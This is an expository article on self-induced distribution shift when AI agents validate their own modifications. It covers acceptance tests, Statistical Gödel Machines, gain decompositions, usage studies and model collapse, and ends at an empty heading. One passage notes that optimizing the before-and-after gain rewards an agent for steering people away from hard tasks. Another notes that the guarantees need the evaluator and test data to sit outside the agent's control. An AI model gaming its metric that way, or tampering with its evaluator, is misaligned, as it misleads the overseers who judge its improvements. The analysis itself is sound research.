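# Self-induced distribution shift and the validation of an agent's own modifications

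## What an acceptance test promises about a self-modification

Self-induced distribution shift occurs when an agent changes itself and thereby changes the tasks, states and data it encounters. A self-modifying agent is software, now usually a large language model with code and tools around it, that makes lasting changes, called modifications, to its own weights, prompt, code, tools or memory. As a safeguard, the agent usually tests a modification on past tasks and keeps it only if the score improves. But those tasks came to the old version of the agent. The new version behaves differently, so it may attract different tasks, reach different states and leave behind different data, in which case the old test no longer matches the conditions the agent faces.

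Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs for a company's engineers. It has stored 500 randomly chosen tasks from recent months, each with automated checks that show whether a solution works. The agent rewrites its own standing instructions so that it reproduces every bug before editing any code. It tests both versions on the 500 tasks, solves 300 with the old instructions and 330 with the new ones, and adopts the change.

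The strength of the evidence from those 30 extra tasks depends on how the two versions' successes overlap. Suppose the new version solved 60 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 30 that the old one solved. The other 410 came out the same either way, so they don't help show which version is better. If the two were equally good, each of the remaining 90 tasks would be equally likely to favor either version, and the chance of 60 or more favoring the new one would be about 0.001, which makes luck a poor explanation. (With a split of 50 to 40, a gain of two percentage points, the chance would be about 0.17, and luck would be a plausible explanation.) The agent has good evidence that the new instructions work better on tasks like the stored ones. It has no evidence yet about how well they will work next month, when engineers who have seen it fix small bugs reliably may start giving it large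 ones.

### Terms

The incumbent, A, is the agent now in use, and the candidate, B, is a modified version that might replace it. An acceptance test is a statistical rule for adopting the candidate only if measured evidence shows it is better than the incumbent. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, here 1 if solved and 0 if not. A distribution gives the probability of each kind of task, and an agent's score on a distribution is its average score over tasks drawn from it. The induced distribution D(A) is the distribution of tasks, states and data that arises when A is deployed, and D(B) is the same for B. Self-induced distribution shift is the change from D(A) to D(B) caused by replacing A with B.

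An example with invented numbers for the coding agent shows why the distinction matters. Suppose A solves 80% of small bugs and 40% of large ones, while B solves 86% and 46%. Under A, half of the tasks are small bugs. Once B is in place, the engineers become more willing to assign large bugs, and only a fifth of the tasks are small ones.

| | Score on D(A) | Score on D(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent A | 60% | 48% |
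| Candidate B | 66% | 54% |

The tested gain compares B with A on the old tasks, D(A), and is +6 points. The before-and-after gain, which the company sees on its dashboard, is B's score on D(B) minus A's score on D(A), or −6 points. The gain on the new tasks compares both agents on D(B) and is also +6 points. So adopting B was right, although performance appears to have dropped. A different candidate could have produced the same test result and been the wrong one to adopt. If B solved 98% of small bugs and 34% of large ones, it would still score 66% on the old tasks, but only 46.8% on the new ones, where A would score 48%.

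The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Here the probability of a large bug goes from 0.5 to 0.8, so the distance is 0.3. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that, for scores between 0 and 1, the before-and-after gain differs from the tested gain by at most this distance.

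### From proofs to tests

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with an ordinary problem-solving method, a procedure for searching for proofs, and axioms about its hardware, code, environment and goal. The program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving a "target theorem" that switching to the new code immediately yields higher utility than continuing with the old code. Continuing includes searching for better rewrites, so the theorem compares the switch with everything the unmodified program might find later.

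Utility in this scheme is the expected sum of all future rewards, given the state of the machine and of an environment that may react to what the machine does. A proof in favour of B would therefore have had to account for the tasks B goes on to attract, and so for self-induced shift.

Such proofs are hard to get. Schmidhuber notes that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine must miss some real improvements, and limits on time and memory rule out more. Some improvements are still easy to prove, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead. Proving that new instructions improve a coding agent is not easy, because the axioms would have to describe how a large language model responds to a paragraph of English and how engineers respond to the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine*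 that, for most changes, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. They give the example of an extra testing tool, which may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

Their own system uses benchmark scores instead of proofs. Over 80 rounds it rewrote the code around a fixed language model and raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. It keeps almost every working variant in an archive and uses the scores to choose which to build on, so it has no acceptance test in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume a higher benchmark score means better coding ability, and so better ability to self-modify. Similar results are now common. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists one system that went from 68.4% to 77.8% on the same benchmark by refining a memory of past code changes, and another that went from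 70.6% to 75.4% by building tools as it worked.

A benchmark score covers less than the target theorem did, because it applies only to the tasks in the benchmark, while the theorem covered whatever would happen after the agent switched to its modified code.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026) uses a statistical guarantee where Schmidhuber used a proof. It gives the clearest available account of what an acceptance test can promise, in five steps.

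1. **Propose.** The agent drafts modifications and may screen them on development tasks.
2. **Freeze.** It picks one candidate and fixes everything about the comparison: the candidate, the incumbent, the score, the way of sampling tasks and the statistical test.
3. **Reserve.** It opens attempt number k and sets aside a share αₖ of a total error budget δ, before seeing any result. One valid schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ = 0.05 the shares are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on, and they never add up to more than 0.05. A failed attempt earns no refund.
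4. **Collect.** It runs candidate and incumbent on the same freshly sampled tasks. For right-or-wrong scores the test is the coin-flip calculation above, which looks only at tasks where the two differ.
5. **Commit or keep.** If the resulting probability is at most αₖ, the agent installs exactly the candidate it froze. Otherwise the incumbent stays. New proposals start from whichever version is then in place.

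The acceptance test's guarantee holds only if the evaluator, the access to test data and the budget accounts are all outside the agent's control.

If the coding agent drew its 500 tasks after freezing the candidate, its result of 0.00103 would pass on any of the first six attempts. It would fail on the seventh, where the allowance falls to 0.00089. The allowance shrinks with each attempt so that the guarantee can cover an unlimited number of them.

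Wu and colleagues tested the full loop on an image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, was right on 3,941 of 25,000 sampled images where its parent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the parent was right, so the system committed it. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on development data, but on a fresh sample it corrected 401 of the incumbent's errors and introduced 405 new ones, so the system kept the incumbent. A second experiment, on numerical integration, ran 2,000 simulated sequences of changes. Adopting whatever passed a quick screen led to at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of them. The full protocol led to none but needed about nine times as many evaluations, and a plain 5% threshold for each test did equally well in this experiment. Both experiments are good demonstrations of error control, but they could not have exposed a self-induced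 shift, because the images and integrals stayed the same whichever version was installed.

The theorem behind the protocol needs a little notation. Fix an evaluation distribution P. Let r(s, Z) be the score of agent state s on task Z, and let

U(s) = E[r(s, Z)], with Z drawn from P.

At attempt k the incumbent is sₖ, the candidate is cₖ, and the true gain is μₖ = U(cₖ) − U(sₖ). A false commitment is an adoption with μₖ ≤ 0. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, the test adopts a non-improving candidate with probability at most αₖ, and that the shares αₖ sum to at most δ. Then

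Pr(the agent ever makes a false commitment) ≤ δ.

The proof adds up the error probabilities of the separate attempts. It does not require the attempts to be independent, which matters because each candidate depends on earlier results.

A corollary turns this into a statement about progress. Suppose the agent's state changes only through accepted candidates, and U is the same function throughout. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

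U(s₁) ≤ U(s₂) ≤ U(s₃) ≤ …,

with a strict increase at every acceptance. The corollary does not guarantee that the agent will accept anything, or that it will end up anywhere near the best possible state.

This all depends on P staying fixed. U is an average over P, so a fixed U means a fixed P. Wu and colleagues write that the corollary's "premises must be reconsidered" if the score, the evaluation distribution or the system's state changes outside the certified transition. They add that dividing time into periods and giving each its own error budget does not solve distribution shift.

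For the coding agent, the natural choice of P is D(A), the tasks it has been getting. After it adopts B, it has two options for the next test, and neither rescues the corollary. It can keep using the old 500 tasks, in which case the chain of improvements holds, but for work the agent no longer does. Or it can collect new tasks from D(B). Each test is then relevant when the agent runs it, and the bound on false commitments still works because it only adds up the errors of separate decisions. But "B beats A on D(A)" and "C beats B on D(B)" do not together imply that C is better than A on any set of tasks.

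Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) make the same assumption in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They prove steady improvement for a rule that combines a validation margin with a cap on the learner's complexity, provided the data are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that when a theorem's hypotheses are violated, its conclusion is no longer certified but may still be true. B may therefore do just as well on its new tasks as on the old ones. Sengupta treats it as an open question whether such tests are safe under the shift that an edit itself causes, even when the acceptance rule includes a correction for that shift.

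### Three ways a passed test can mislead

**Sampling error** occurs when the tasks come from the right distribution but are too few, or when the agent's own randomness blurs the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is picked. According to its power analysis, as summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs of the full 500 tasks, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. One system in the survey of self-evolving agents went from 70.6% to 72.0%, a gain of 1.4 points, which is smaller than the variation between single runs.

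Testing many edits on the same problems increases the risk of accepting one that doesn't help. In *PACE* (2026), ZayxShawn had a separate language model propose edits to the prompts of small language models, and kept any edit that raised the small model's score on the same 40 problems. Each series of proposals contained one truly useful edit. Between 30% and 42% of the kept edits brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 problems. More runs, fresh samples and an error budget all help prevent such false acceptances, and the Statistical Gödel Machine controls this kind of error.

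A test set can be unrepresentative even before anything changes, because its tasks differ from the agent's real work. A benchmark of Python issues may be a poor guide to how an agent performs for users who write Java. No error budget fixes this, because the test still measures average performance on the wrong tasks. Reusing the test set can make the problem worse. Wu and colleagues prove that an agent can draw repeatedly from one frozen pool of test items without invalidating the statistics, but the certificate covers only accuracy on that pool. An agent that learns the pool through repeated feedback can improve on it without improving elsewhere. The remedy is to sample test tasks from those the incumbent actually receives.

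**A shift caused by the adoption itself.** If the coding agent had an unlimited random sample of its current tasks, neither of the other two failures would occur. The tested gain would be exact, but B's later performance could still differ from it, because D(B) is not D(A). Cai and colleagues define this case by assuming that, under fixed outside conditions, each agent has its own distribution of tasks once the stream of work has settled. That separates the agent's effect from drift that would have happened anyway, such as the company switching to another programming language. The agent contributes nothing to the shift if it keeps the incumbent. If it adopts the candidate, its contribution may be small or large, and it cannot tell which from the stored tasks. The agent can sample D(A) at any time by recording its own work, but D(B) remains hypothetical until B is in use.

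## The gap between the tested gain and what happens after adoption

The tested gain, the before-and-after gain and the gain on the new tasks can be written as formulas. Let S(X, D) be agent X's average score on distribution D. Then

tested gain = S(B, D(A)) − S(A, D(A))

before-and-after gain = S(B, D(B)) − S(A, D(A))

gain on the new tasks = S(B, D(B)) − S(A, D(B)).

The tested gain and the change after adoption can differ much more than in the bug-fixing example. Suppose every task is either easy or hard, and A solves 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Under A, 80% of tasks are easy. After adoption, people trust the agent with harder work, and only 20% of tasks are easy. The table compares two candidates. Both solve 90% of easy tasks, but the first solves 50% of hard ones and the second only 35%.

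| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A on D(A) | 72% | 72% |
| B on D(A) | 82% | 79% |
| A on D(B) | 48% | 48% |
| B on D(B) | 58% | 46% |
| Tested gain | +10 | +7 |
| Before-and-after gain | −14 | −26 |
| Gain on the new tasks | +10 | −2 |

The first candidate is better than A at both kinds of task, but the success rate still falls by 14 points when it takes over. The second candidate also passes the test, but A would now do the work slightly better. This candidate stops being the better agent once hard tasks make up more than two thirds of the total. The success rate drops in both cases, so you can't tell from the drop alone which adoption was a mistake.

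The first candidate's drop is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better in every group but worse in the combined data. *Causal Confirmation Measures* gives the example of a kidney stone treatment that had a higher success rate than the alternative for both small and large stones, but a lower rate overall, 78% against 83%. Doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. A better coding agent can likewise have a lower overall success rate if it receives harder tasks.

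Recent acceptance tests estimate the tested gain more reliably, but they still cover only that gain. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of adopted modifications that make the agent worse by more than a set tolerance. On question-answering and programming benchmarks, 46% of the changes adopted by a simple "keep any higher score" rule were inferior, against 3% with their method. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study agents that reuse one benchmark for many rounds. Their method gives the search for new candidates only the identity of the winner, never its score. With a probability chosen in advance, every adopted modification is then a real improvement on the task distribution that the benchmark represents. In runs of 200 rounds, the method made no false adoptions,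 while the share of false adoptions reached 20.7% for some rival methods. Like the guarantee of the Statistical Gödel Machine, both guarantees apply to one fixed distribution of tasks.

### Splitting the change into two parts

Adding and subtracting B's score on the old tasks, S(B, D(A)), splits the before-and-after gain:

S(B, D(B)) − S(A, D(A)) = [S(B, D(A)) − S(A, D(A))] + [S(B, D(B)) − S(B, D(A))].

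The first bracket is the tested gain, which is all the acceptance test measures. The second is the shift term, B's score on the new tasks minus its score on the old ones. For the first candidate, the shift term is 58 − 82 = −24 points. Adding this to the tested gain of 10 points gives the 14-point drop.

The split also works in the other order, with A's score on the new tasks as the intermediate step. The before-and-after gain is then the gain on the new tasks plus the change in A's score between the two mixes. For the second candidate, that is −2 − 24 = −26. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this order to diagnose a drop in a deployed model's performance, attributing part of the drop to a change in the inputs and the rest to a change in how the model's errors depend on them.

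Economists have used the same algebra since 1973, under the name Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, for example to split the wage gap between men and women into a part due to different work experience and a part due to different pay for the same experience. The size of each part depends on which group serves as the reference. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) examined whether switching the reference group can reverse a conclusion. They compared the death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of data on intensive-care patients. With linear regression, the switch changed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets, although only 2 of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With a pretrained transformer, there were reversals in 76 subsets, 19 of them significant. They also prove that such reversals can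 occur without any sampling noise, so a larger dataset doesn't remove them. Likewise, no number of test tasks would have brought the second candidate's tested gain into line with its gain on the new tasks.

### How large the effect of the shift can be

The shift term has a simple upper limit. Let v(t) be B's expected score on task t, and let p(t) and q(t) be the probabilities of that task under D(A) and D(B). Then

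S(B, D(B)) − S(B, D(A)) = Σ v(t) [q(t) − p(t)].

As some tasks become more common and others rarer, the total probability that moves between them is the total variation distance d. In the worst case, it all moves from the tasks where B scores highest to those where it scores lowest. The shift term is therefore at most R × d in size, where R is the difference between B's highest and lowest expected scores across tasks.

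In the example, the probability of a hard task rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so d is 0.6. If the first candidate has a 90% chance of solving each easy task and a 50% chance of solving each hard one, R is 40 points and the bound is 24 points, which equals the loss that occurred. The bound is always exact when there are only two levels of difficulty, but it can be far too pessimistic when there are more. For example, if engineers switch from sending login bugs to sending payment bugs, d could be 1, but the success rate won't change if B solves half of each.

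An agent that knows nothing about R has to assume it is the full 100 points. A tested gain of 10 points then guarantees a before-and-after gain only if less than a tenth of the work changes (d < 0.1). If R is 40 points, up to a quarter can change. Many published gains are smaller than 10 points. With a gain of 4.8 points and an unknown R, the guarantee fails if one task in twenty changes.

A similar bound applies to the gain on the new tasks. Let g(t) be B's expected score on task t minus A's. The gain on the new tasks differs from the tested gain by at most the range of g times d. For the first candidate, g is 10 points on every task, so its range is zero and changing the mix of tasks cannot affect the gain. For the second, g is +10 on easy tasks and −5 on hard ones. Its range is 15 points, so the gain can change by at most 15 × 0.6 = 9 points, which is the full drop from +7 to −2. The gain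 can be much more stable than the success rate, because tasks that are hard for B are often hard for A too. In the worst case it is less stable, since g can range from −100 to +100 points.

### Adding an advance bound to the acceptance test

The main theorems of Cai and colleagues assume that users bring the same tasks whichever agent is in use. An appendix drops this assumption and gives each agent its own task distribution, but that distribution cannot depend on the sequence of modifications that produced the agent. This fairly strong condition excludes, for instance, engineers who stop sending hard tasks after a bad month and don't start again when the agent improves.

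The before-and-after gain is then at least the tested gain minus d, by the identity and the bound above with R at its maximum of 1. To turn this into an acceptance rule, Cai and colleagues separate the tasks that the incumbent fails from those it gets right. Let L be the part of the tested gain that comes from the failed tasks, Z the incumbent's failure rate, and C the average size of the change in expected score on the other tasks. The tested gain is at least L − (1 − Z)C, because at worst every change on those other tasks is a loss. So

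before-and-after gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)C − d.

The rule adopts the candidate if the measured L is at least some threshold τ, the measured C is at most some limit c, and

τ > e_L + (1 − Z + e_Z)(c + e_C) + b.

Here Z is the measured failure rate, and e_L, e_Z and e_C are allowances for sampling error. The last term, b, is the advance bound, which is a limit, known before adoption, on the effect of the shift. The rule supports a claim about the tested gain without b, and including b extends that claim to the before-and-after gain. If b holds only with some probability, the risk that it fails counts toward the error budget.

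Some invented numbers illustrate how much this raises τ. Suppose the incumbent fails 28% of its tasks, as A does, and the rule allows an average change of 2 points on the rest. Let the sampling allowances be 2 points for L and 1 point each for Z and C. Without an advance bound, τ must exceed 2 + 0.73 × 3, or about 4.2 points. With b at 5 points, it must exceed 9.2. With b at 24 points, the actual effect in the example, it must exceed 28.2. Repairing every failure would add only 28 points, so no candidate could pass.

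The agent can't obtain b by watching the tasks that arrive after adoption, because b is meant to help it decide whether to adopt B. Cai and colleagues describe how to estimate the effect after adoption. One sorts tasks into categories, counts how often each occurs under A and under B, takes half the sum of the absolute differences, and adds the most by which an agent's expected score can vary within a category. This requires counts for B, which exist only once B is in use.

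Even the later estimate needs a lot of data. With two categories, their formula gives a 95% margin of error on the distance of about 0.18 for 500 tasks from each agent, and about 0.04 for 10,000.

Sengupta's system has the same timing problem. It uses rewards collected in deployment to estimate how a change to prompts or tools affects the task distribution, so the estimate can inform the next decision but not the one that produced the data. Using past shifts to set b for a new candidate assumes that it won't move the tasks more than its predecessors did. Cai and colleagues list the need for a bound before deployment as a limitation of their theory. The bound has to come from outside the test, for example from a cap on how much of the work B may receive at first.

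The advance bound covers only the agent's own effect. If the tasks also drift for outside reasons, the total distance is at most the sum of the agent's effect and the outside drift.

### Which gain should count as improvement

The before-and-after gain compares each agent on the work it would get, which seems to be what a user cares about. But optimizing for this gain rewards an agent for discouraging people from sending it hard tasks. Suppose a third candidate is worse than A at both kinds of task, solving 75% of easy ones and 35% of hard ones. It is so unhelpful with hard tasks that people stop sending them. With only easy tasks left, it scores 75%, three points more than A did, although A would score 80% on the same tasks.

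This gain also gives equal weight to every solved task. Out of 100 tasks, A solved 64 easy ones and 8 hard ones, while the first candidate solves 18 easy ones and 40 hard ones. If solving a hard task is worth more than about 1.4 times as much as solving an easy one, adopting the candidate made the agent's work more valuable even though its success rate fell.

The gain on the new tasks avoids both problems because it compares the agents on identical work. It is the right measure for deciding whether to hand today's tasks back to A, but it can mislead when B has made the work harder. Suppose B fixes bugs quickly but leaves the code tangled, so later bugs are harder to fix. If B handles those later bugs better than A would, its gain on the new tasks is positive. The company might still have been better off never adopting B, and the before-and-after loss would then reflect real damage.

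The better measure therefore depends on why the tasks changed. If people chose to give the agent harder work, the gain on the new tasks is a fair measure of improvement. If the agent itself made the tasks harder, the before-and-after gain must also count, preferably with tasks weighted by their value. Quintero and colleagues found no general way to choose between the two reference groups in their setting, and recommend always reporting both results. That makes sense here too, partly because it stops a developer from reporting only the more flattering number.

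### Improvement on every task

One kind of candidate needs no advance bound to be sure of its gain on the new tasks. Suppose B's expected score is at least as high as A's on every possible task, so that g(t) ≥ 0 for all t. For any distribution D,

S(B, D) − S(A, D) = Σ D(t) g(t) ≥ 0,

because an average of numbers that are never negative can't be negative. This includes D(B), whatever it turns out to be. The condition is also necessary. If B is worse on even one task, it loses under a mix that consists only of that task.

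The success rate can still fall, as it did with the first candidate. The argument also holds only if a "task" includes everything that affects the score, such as the state of the code and the wording of the request. Otherwise B could do worse on what looks like the same task. Better averages in both the easy and the hard group are enough only if the mix of tasks within each group stays the same.

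An average score can't show that a candidate meets this condition. The second candidate gained 7 points on average but lost 5 on hard tasks. For right-or-wrong scores, Sun and colleagues' test uses the same coin-flip calculation as the bug-fixing example, in which the candidate passed clearly despite doing worse on 30 tasks. Some of those 30 results may be bad luck, since the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. But checking whether B is 10 points worse on a single task would take roughly 300 runs of each agent on that task, if both succeed about half the time.

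Cai and colleagues calculate how much an average can hide. Suppose B's advantage has mean m and standard deviation s across tasks. In any group that makes up at least a share w of the tasks, the average advantage is at least

m − s√((1 − w)/w).

For the second candidate, m is 7 points and s is 6. With w = 0.2, the formula gives 7 − 12 = −5, which is the candidate's actual result on hard tasks. If m stayed at 7, s would have to be below 3.5 points to rule out a loss in any group that makes up at least a fifth of the tasks, and below 0.7 points to rule one out in any group that makes up at least 1%.

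A stricter test limits the average change among the most affected tasks, say the top 5%, instead of among all tasks. On tasks the incumbent already handles well, this protects every group of at least that size, but in the worst case it takes about 20 times as many observations. It doesn't protect smaller groups or tasks that A never receives, and either could become a large part of the work after adoption.

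Improvement on every task is easier to guarantee through a candidate's design than through testing. A candidate could run the incumbent first and try a new method only when the incumbent's solution fails the task's automated checks. If the checks are reliable and extra running time is not penalized, this candidate solves everything the incumbent solves. Schmidhuber's faster subroutine offers a similar guarantee because it produces the same output sooner. Most changes to prompts or weights offer no such guarantee. For example, an instruction to reproduce every bug before editing code may help on most tasks but use up the agent's whole time limit on a bug that appears only once a week.

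## How an agent changes the tasks, people and data it meets

D(B) can differ from D(A) because people bring the agent different tasks, because they and other systems change how they deal with it, or because the agent's own output comes back later as input. (Within a single task, an agent that acts differently also reaches different states, such as a half-edited file that the incumbent would never have left.)

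A change that follows a modification to the agent may have another cause. Users gain experience, new users arrive and the developer updates the product around the agent, often in the same weeks. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates the component that changed from the effects visible in the data, but leaves open how to infer an unknown cause from those effects. Usage records can show that the tasks changed, but attributing that change to the agent requires a comparison with users who didn't get the new version, or with a period when users lost access to it.

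### Harder, longer and new tasks

A better agent changes the tasks it is given. When it succeeds at something the incumbent failed at and a user notices, the user hands over work they would otherwise have done themselves or dropped. This doesn't happen if nobody notices, if checking the result takes as long as doing the work, or if the user has nothing harder to hand over.

Usage data from Anthropic fit this account. Anthropic (2025) analyzed 200,000 transcripts of its own staff using its coding agent, Claude Code, in February and August 2025. Between those months, average task complexity rose from 3.2 (fixing an import error, for example) to 3.8 (building a caching system) on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of transcripts that involved new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. Anthropic also surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted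 work without Claude. A test set drawn from work done before the agent was available would probably not include those tasks.

OpenAI's figures show a larger change. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, the company's coding and office-work agent. Some of the tasks users gave Codex would take an experienced person more than eight hours. The share of individual users who submitted at least one such task rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

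That number probably overstates how much the mix of tasks changed, because a user who submits more tasks is more likely to submit at least one long one. If 1% of tasks are long, someone who submits 5 has a 5% chance of including a long one, and someone who submits 50 has a 39% chance. The number of weekly users also grew more than fivefold over the same months, fastest outside software development, and OpenAI launched new apps. The tenfold rise could reflect better models, more experienced users, heavier use or different users, and the data don't separate these causes.

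Some evidence suggests that model capability is not the only cause. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops or a person interrupts it. The 99.9th percentile of this time rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, but if capability were the only cause, the time should have jumped at each release. The trend is also not always upward. Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026) found that the average task on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, belonged to slightly lower-paid work in February 2026 than in November 2025.

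Model releases have known dates, so researchers can compare use just before and just after an upgrade, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, did this for five upgrades of Claude models, using 15,442 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 1,208 developers who switched. Hua found no change in the length of descriptions, the number of files per request or the frequency of new features, all of which one would expect to increase if the new models had immediately attracted harder work. The share of pull requests that developers opened in their own repositories did rise, from 64.3% to 74.5%, but the developers chose when to switch, so the new model may not be the reason.

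A US export control directive created a stronger, unplanned study design on June 12, 2026, when it cut off all access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, three days after the model's release. Most users switched to a model that scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Because the government set the dates, the users' own plans can't explain the switch. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had not. In the first group, the share of pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, then rose to 26.9% when access returned. The type of work barely changed throughout, and so did the share of pull requests that developers merged (accepted into the project) within a week. That share was 1.4 points higher with Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

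This is the best evidence on whether the model itself changes the tasks, and it shows no sign of such an effect. But the evidence is limited, because the developers had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it and the measures capture little about how hard a task was. Hua suspects that developers mostly delegate work that the older models could already do, in which case few tasks would have needed Fable 5's extra ability.

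The monthly and weekly findings are compatible if users hand over harder work only as they come to trust an agent. Some engineers Anthropic interviewed described this progression, from asking simple questions to delegating most of their coding. If that is typical, a candidate's first week is a poor guide to D(B), because the tasks are still changing.

The same channel interfered with a study by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In the experiment, which began in August 2025, 57 developers listed tasks from their open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When surveyed, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped most. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who returned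 from its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits. Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the estimates are likely lower bounds on the time saved.

Better AI tools are one explanation for the withholding, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The practice also predates the latest tools. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in METR's first study, in early 2025, describes keeping important or daunting tasks out of the study.

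Tasks were randomized after developers submitted them, so the tasks done with and without AI had the same expected mix. This design can measure a gain on given tasks, but not whether the tool changes which tasks people bring. Measuring that requires randomly assigning people or whole teams to the incumbent or the candidate over the same months and comparing what each group submits. METR lists randomizing by developer as an option, but warns that it would reduce statistical power and make it harder to recruit people who might have to work without AI.

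### People and systems that respond to the agent

Users also change how they supervise an agent. In the autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Because people stop fewer of an agent's errors in advance and correct more of them midway, an unchanged agent can perform differently after a few months.

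Experience probably explains most of this, though the comparison is between users at different stages. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and some may have just changed a default setting they disliked. Following the same accounts over time would address the first problem. To learn whether a particular modification changes supervision, the developer would still have to give it to a random subset of users.

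In medicine, acting on a system's prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) simulate an example in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that can be pictured as a hospital alarm. Before the alarm exists, a bad outcome occurs in about half of all cases. A model trained on those records raises an alarm whenever the predicted risk exceeds 50%. Staff act on every alarm and prevent the outcome. The patients are the same as before, but those with the riskiest features now do well. Performative prediction is the formal theory of such responses.

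Boeken and colleagues use the term "retraining effect" for the change in the average outcome when a retrained model replaces the old one. For an agent, this is the before-and-after gain. They show that the effect can't be estimated from records collected under the old model without further assumptions. One can instead randomize which model is in use, or measure, under both models, the variables through which the model affects the outcome, such as the treatment that staff choose. In practice, people seldom check the effect. They cite a review of the medical AI devices that the US regulator approved between 2015 and 2020, which found hardly any evaluations after deployment.

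Attackers adapt deliberately. If a company replaces its spam filter, for example, senders can try new wordings until some get through, and stored spam will not include those wordings. A rise in missed spam after the replacement could also come from a campaign that would have happened anyway. Running both filters on the same incoming mail shows which one catches more spam, but senders only adapt to the filter that controls delivery. To measure their response, the company would have to use each filter to control delivery for a separate, randomly chosen group of accounts.

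### Output that returns as input

The hospital alarm fails when the hospital retrains it on records from the period when it was in use. High-risk patients appear safe in those records because staff treated them. The retrained model therefore no longer raises an alarm for such patients, so staff stop treating them and the bad outcomes return. An acceptance test on recent records would have favored the retrained model, because it predicts those records better than its predecessor does.

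This simulation is built so that the alarm causes the misleading records, but real records can mislead in the same way without any alarm. A hospital dataset inspired Boeken and colleagues. In it, pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others because doctors already treated them more aggressively.

Agents built on language models write much of their own future input. Such an agent may summarize a finished task in its memory, retrieve the summary months later for a similar task, and store a new summary based partly on the old one. An omission in the first summary then carries over into later ones. Code and documentation the agent writes can have the same effect, and so can its text if a developer trains a later version on it.

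The extreme case is a model that learns only from its predecessor's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. Each generation predicted real text less well, a decline they called model collapse. The decline was much smaller when every generation also trained on a tenth of the original data.

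Rare content is especially likely to be lost by chance. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks are of some unusual type, and the next version learns only from a random sample of 100 tasks. The chance that the sample contains none of that type is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the type is missing, it can't return if each later sample comes only from the previous one.

Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that collapse depends heavily on whether the old data is thrown away. In a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each synthetic dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate alongside the real data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation value. Their experiments with language and image models followed the same pattern. Collapse is still a real risk for a developer who discards the original data, but it's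 no longer reasonable to expect it by default in models trained partly on synthetic text. The researchers in both sets of experiments controlled where all the data came from, so the cause is clear. To identify the cause in a deployed agent, one could compare copies that can read their own notes with copies that can't.

An agent that modifies itself should therefore keep its original tasks and human-written records, and label what it wrote, although the old records still describe only D(A).

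### When selection rewards the shift

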